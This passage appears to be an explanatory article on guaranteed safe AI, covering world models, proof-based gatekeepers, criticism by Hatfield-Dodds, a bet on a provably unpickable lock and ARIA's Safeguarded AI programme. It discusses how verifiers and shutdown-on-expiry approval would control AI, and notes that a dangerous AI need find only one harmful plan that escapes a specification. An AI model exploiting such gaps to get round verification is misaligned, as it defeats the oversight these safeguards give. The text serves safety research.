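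Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers and some parts of self-driving cars. Writing models this way gives them the best understanding of their assumptions, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt it would work for an economy or an ecosystem. They suggest having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code that includes random choices. People can read and test such code, although its predictions may still be inaccurate.

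Another option is to learn the model from data. Many learning methods become confidently wrong in new situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues want to keep several theories in play and weigh each by the evidence. Suppose one theory says that a safety valve sticks once in 100 uses, another says once in 10, and both seem equally likely at first. The valve then works 20 times in a row. The first theory gave this a probability of 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, and the second 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. Their weights become 87 and 13 percent, and the chance that the valve sticks next time is

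0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.1 ≈ 2.2 percent

A program that only counted past failures would put the risk at zero. A more cautious verifier might ignore the weights and use the worse theory's figure of 10 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to support both the weighted and the worst-case calculation, because sometimes there is no sound basis for the weights. Neither calculation helps if the true theory isn't on the list. With a realistic number of theories, exact calculation is usually too slow, so the computer has to approximate.

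The most ambitious proposal is to derive world models from the laws of physics and prove that each simplification is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this would take immense computation. They also note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

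### Can a proof cover the physical world?

A proof applies to a real machine only if its symbols describe that machine correctly. Critics of guaranteed safe AI consider this the main obstacle. One of the paper's examples is a system that checks whether a DNA sequence could be used to make something dangerous. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a new virus's effect on a whole person is far beyond current capabilities.

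Supporters reply that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. Researchers in formal methods call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything the real system could do and perhaps much that it couldn't. For example, if a plan can meet any electricity demand between 25 and 45 gigawatts, the model only has to show that tomorrow's demand will fall in that range. For the virus, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test wouldn't require simulating a human body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too.

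It can be difficult, even in simple arithmetic, to find a range that is wide enough to be correct but narrow enough to be useful. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a program that tracks only the range of each term will calculate that the result lies between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, or between −1 and 1. That range is correct but too wide to be useful, and in a long calculation such errors can grow at every step. Better software can detect that both terms are the same x, but critics doubt that anyone can do the equivalent for human behaviour.

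Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubts about the model weaken the guarantee. If a plan is provably safe in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes.

| Chance of a model error per step | Guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps |
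|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |

The bound is pessimistic, since most errors in a model don't cause an accident. But it shows how accurate a model has to be before a proof adds much. Somebody also still has to justify the value of ε. One remedy in the paper is to approve the AI only for a short period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

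They also reply that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them visible. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but not to call the result a guarantee. Their other reply is that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI needs to find only one harmful plan that works, while a guarantee has to rule out all of them. The AI's predictions might also be accurate but impossible for anyone to inspect.

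### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, made a related criticism in the 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argued that the three-part framework moves the safety problem rather than solving it, because developers have to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

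The criticism is fair, but moving the problem can help. A proof lets a reviewer ignore how the AI reached its answer and check only the specification and the model. This saves a lot of work if the model is a page of equations about a water tank, but it may save very little if the model is a million lines of AI-written code about a city.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks are far too large for verification tools, since even a small language model has billions of parameters, and that treating their rounded arithmetic as exact makes any conclusion irrelevant. This counts against proofs about the network itself, but Dalrymple and colleagues mostly want to verify what the network produces. A proposed timetable for a power station can be short even if the network that produced it is enormous. The objection still applies if the output is another neural network that will control something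 in real time.

A third argument is that if developers may use AI only to write verified software, their products will be less competitive at the tasks where machine learning is strongest. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a tool is easy to turn into an agent, since anyone can ask it for the best next action in a loop. A gatekeeper would stop this only if everyone had to use one. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that technical solutions aren't enough unless the whole world adopts them.

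The two sides are partly discussing different proposals about DNA. Hatfield-Dodds attacks the idea of proving that a sequence is safe for humans, which would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In one passage, Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens, and a program can check for those by comparing a sequence with a list. But in their DNA example, they go further and ask for a bound on the risk of any harmful use. A list won't catch a new pathogen, and a machine that made only approved sequences would block much new research.

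### A bet about a lock

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) listed 14 projects that could advance the field. The eighth was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the discussion below the list, Hatfield-Dodds praised this as a compact test of the whole approach and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Hatfield-Dodds had declined to be an author of the 2024 paper, considering it "uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification and overly dismissive of other approaches".

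One of the paper's authors took the bet, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified lock design, with a proof that it can't be mechanically picked, and at least three consistent copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys and be public in advance. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. If nobody makes a credible attempt, both sides give half their stakes to charity.

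The first deadline is weeks away, in early December 2026. At these odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the lock has more than a 9 percent chance of success, so accepting it didn't require much confidence. Losing the bet would also be weak evidence against the idea if nobody had seriously tried to build the lock.

The lock still illustrates the disagreement. A designer could separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a lockpicker's tools couldn't reach anything that reveals the right key. A proof could then show that the lock resists every tool that fits a definition of "picking". But somebody has to write that definition, and a clever lockpicker will look for a method it leaves out.

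### Attackers with powerful AI

Omohundro argues for proofs on the grounds that attackers will be looking for flaws. Goldhaber and Omohundro write that current security barely keeps human attackers out, and they expect attackers with powerful AI to do far more damage. Testing gives poor protection against them. Few users would ever have met the Pentium's division fault by chance, but an attacker who knew the right numbers could have triggered it every time. A proof that covers all inputs rules out such faults.

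An intelligent attacker also makes the proof's assumptions less likely to hold. The (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation becomes unreliable, because an attacker will steer the system towards situations in which the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. They propose extending the proofs down to the hardware, with sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. Each extension blocks some attacks but adds another model that must be right.

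In the discussion below the project list, Omohundro argued that defences against AI attacks will need rules, and that attackers will probably exploit any rules that are not formal and proven robust. A reader with experience in cryptography later objected that cryptography had needed decades to define much simpler concepts. Both points can be true, since a good specification can be necessary and still take a long time to write.

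Goldhaber and Omohundro's forecasts have a mixed record. In August 2024 they reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level within about two years, which was roughly right. They also described a hopeful scenario in which groups would adapt an open model in 2025 to produce verified software, and vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear worldwide, but in 2026 researchers were still verifying one kernel or cryptographic library at a time.

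### ARIA's original plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the most direct test of these ideas so far. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, designed it and was its first director. The original thesis, from early 2024, promised a proof of concept in at least one narrow field, where AI would improve on existing practice in both performance and robustness. The demonstration was also supposed to help build political agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

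The programme had three parts. The first would create languages and tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. The second would give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to one non-profit to develop the machine learning. The third would apply the gatekeeper to problems such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

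### Two cancellations

ARIA dropped the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. It had already paid for a first phase, which gave up to five teams three and a half months to prepare full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that over the previous year "every frontier model has more capability than I expected at that point in time". A specialised team seemed much less valuable, because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". Dalrymple had already told colleagues that they would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

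The money went to the tools instead. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro had similarly recommended preparing for powerful future AI tools rather than undertaking large projects with existing ones. They thought that within two years, software might produce a verified industrial controller in an afternoon. In 2026, Ho and colleagues' agents took about a week to verify another cryptographic algorithm, which was slower than an afternoon but much closer to that than to the old pace.

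ARIA also cancelled the planned second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Teams from the first round could finish their projects, and a few might get extensions.

ARIA again cited the speed of AI progress, which it said had disproved the plan's assumption that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do serious harm as well as good. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to such AI than an ordinary chatbot. The demonstration would have had more influence if companies had been withholding their most capable models, but they were already releasing them.

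Neither explanation mentions a technical failure. ARIA ended both plans before the main work had begun, so its decisions provide no evidence of whether a gatekeeper can safely run a power grid. They are more relevant to the political half of the plan, which depended on AI companies waiting for a safer method of release.

### A new director and a new thesis

Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann became programme director. Ammann had also co-written the 2024 paper and had helped run the programme since before it began. ARIA said the contracts, funding and objectives for the tools would stay the same.

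The new thesis appeared in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the changes: AI is progressing faster, and "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme therefore no longer tries to change how companies release their most powerful models. It will concentrate instead on making society more resilient, using AI to strengthen the systems that those models might attack or damage.

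The plans for the tools have become more ambitious. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for modelling systems that combine software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. Large numbers of AI agents would work on these models at the same time, in a database that can reject any change that lacks a valid proof. Ammann compares the goal to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most business databases.

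The toolkit should also store certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until a system settles. Suppose a heating controller halves the gap x between the actual and the desired temperature every minute. The quantity V = x² then falls to (x/2)² = x²/4, a quarter of its previous value. This calculation covers every starting temperature, so there is no need to simulate each one. For a neural controller, AI could train a second network to serve as V, and a small checker would confirm that it always falls. This is one answer to Hatfield-Dodds's point about the size of neural networks, as long as the check is manageable.

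The thesis also discusses problems that critics had raised. As agents take over the proofs, people's trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so Ammann wants tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. One open challenge Ammann lists is giving anyone who receives a proof good reason to believe that it describes the system they have rather than a different one. Another is how the people affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable.

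Cybersecurity comes first among the applications, partly because HACMS had already shown that verified components could withstand professional attackers. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their signals over the internet, and had pointed out that feedback comes much faster in information technology. The critics' main objection is also weakest for software, because its behaviour follows from code that a prover can analyse. The threat to computer systems is urgent too. Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

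### Since June 2026

The first cybersecurity call, which closed on 1 July 2026, had one track for teams that build and verify critical components and another for a team that attacks them. In early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still listed the announcement of the winners as due "in the coming months".

By then ARIA had also opened a rolling call for more builders, and it reviews applications every quarter. The teams will work in eight-week cycles to build software that is good enough for real use and has machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Each team must state which attacks its proof covers, and a central partner will then try to break the system. This tests the specification as well as the code, since an attacker can succeed by doing something the stated threat model leaves out. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects and may make no awards in some quarters.

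On the physical side, a team led by the start-up HASH laid groundwork by interviewing more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and building mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA reports that the team has identified promising uses and is working with industrial partners to build and test them. Supply chains are a sensible early case because their stocks, orders and delivery times are already numbers, and there is usually time for a verifier to check a plan before it is used.

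### Other work in 2025 and 2026

Work outside ARIA has also moved towards software. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark promotes "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and AI produces both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. He also conjectures that more intelligent neural networks will be able to turn more of what they know into ordinary code that a verifier can check. If this untested conjecture is right, more capable future systems could be easier to replace with verified programs than current ones.

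*GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a talk by Theodore Ehrenborg on benchmarks for AI-assisted verification. According to the announcement, the methods behind the most impressive AI proofs in mathematics don't carry over directly to software.

Some people in the field now claim less than the word "guaranteed" suggests. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post from October 2025, states that a proof can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification matches the world. It predicts that computer security will still depend on several imperfect layers, even where one is verified, and proposes starting with widely used infrastructure such as SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers.
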